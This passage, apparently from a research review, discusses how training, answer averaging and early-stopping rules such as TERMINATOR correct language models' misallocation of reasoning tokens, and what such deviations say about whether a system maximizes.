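Training and practice already remove some deviations from the ideal. Training with a penalty on tokens shortens reasoning, and practice with shared budgets reduces the dependence on order. But training that put penalties in the prompt had weak effects, so training may be better at setting one fixed standard than at teaching a model to adjust its standard to the circumstances.

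A program outside the model can correct some mistakes without any training. For example, splitting the tokens equally beat the models' own allocations in Fan and colleagues' longest exams. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged, so a program that combines answers this way reduces random errors but not systematic ones. Combining attempts is harder for actions in the world, which an agent often can't undo and repeat.

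Outside rules have been less successful at deciding when a single attempt should end. *TERMINATOR* (2026) trained a predictor of the point where the reasoning first reaches its final answer, and it gave the best available trade-off between accuracy and length in 14 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But Zhou, Rong and Lin replayed 44 versions of such rules on their smallest model, and every version that saved tokens lowered accuracy, by 0.9 to 45.5 points. Nguyen and colleagues found that some answers that stayed correct after an early stop had weaker supporting reasoning.

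The deviations that are easiest to remove, such as wasted tokens and dependence on order, are also the weakest evidence of whether a system maximizes. Misjudged progress is harder to remove, but developers have good reason to try, since better judgement makes a model cheaper to run and more accurate. A standard that ignores the stakes would last longest if developers chose to keep it even when a policy without it earned more, but so far they have treated it as a fault to correct.
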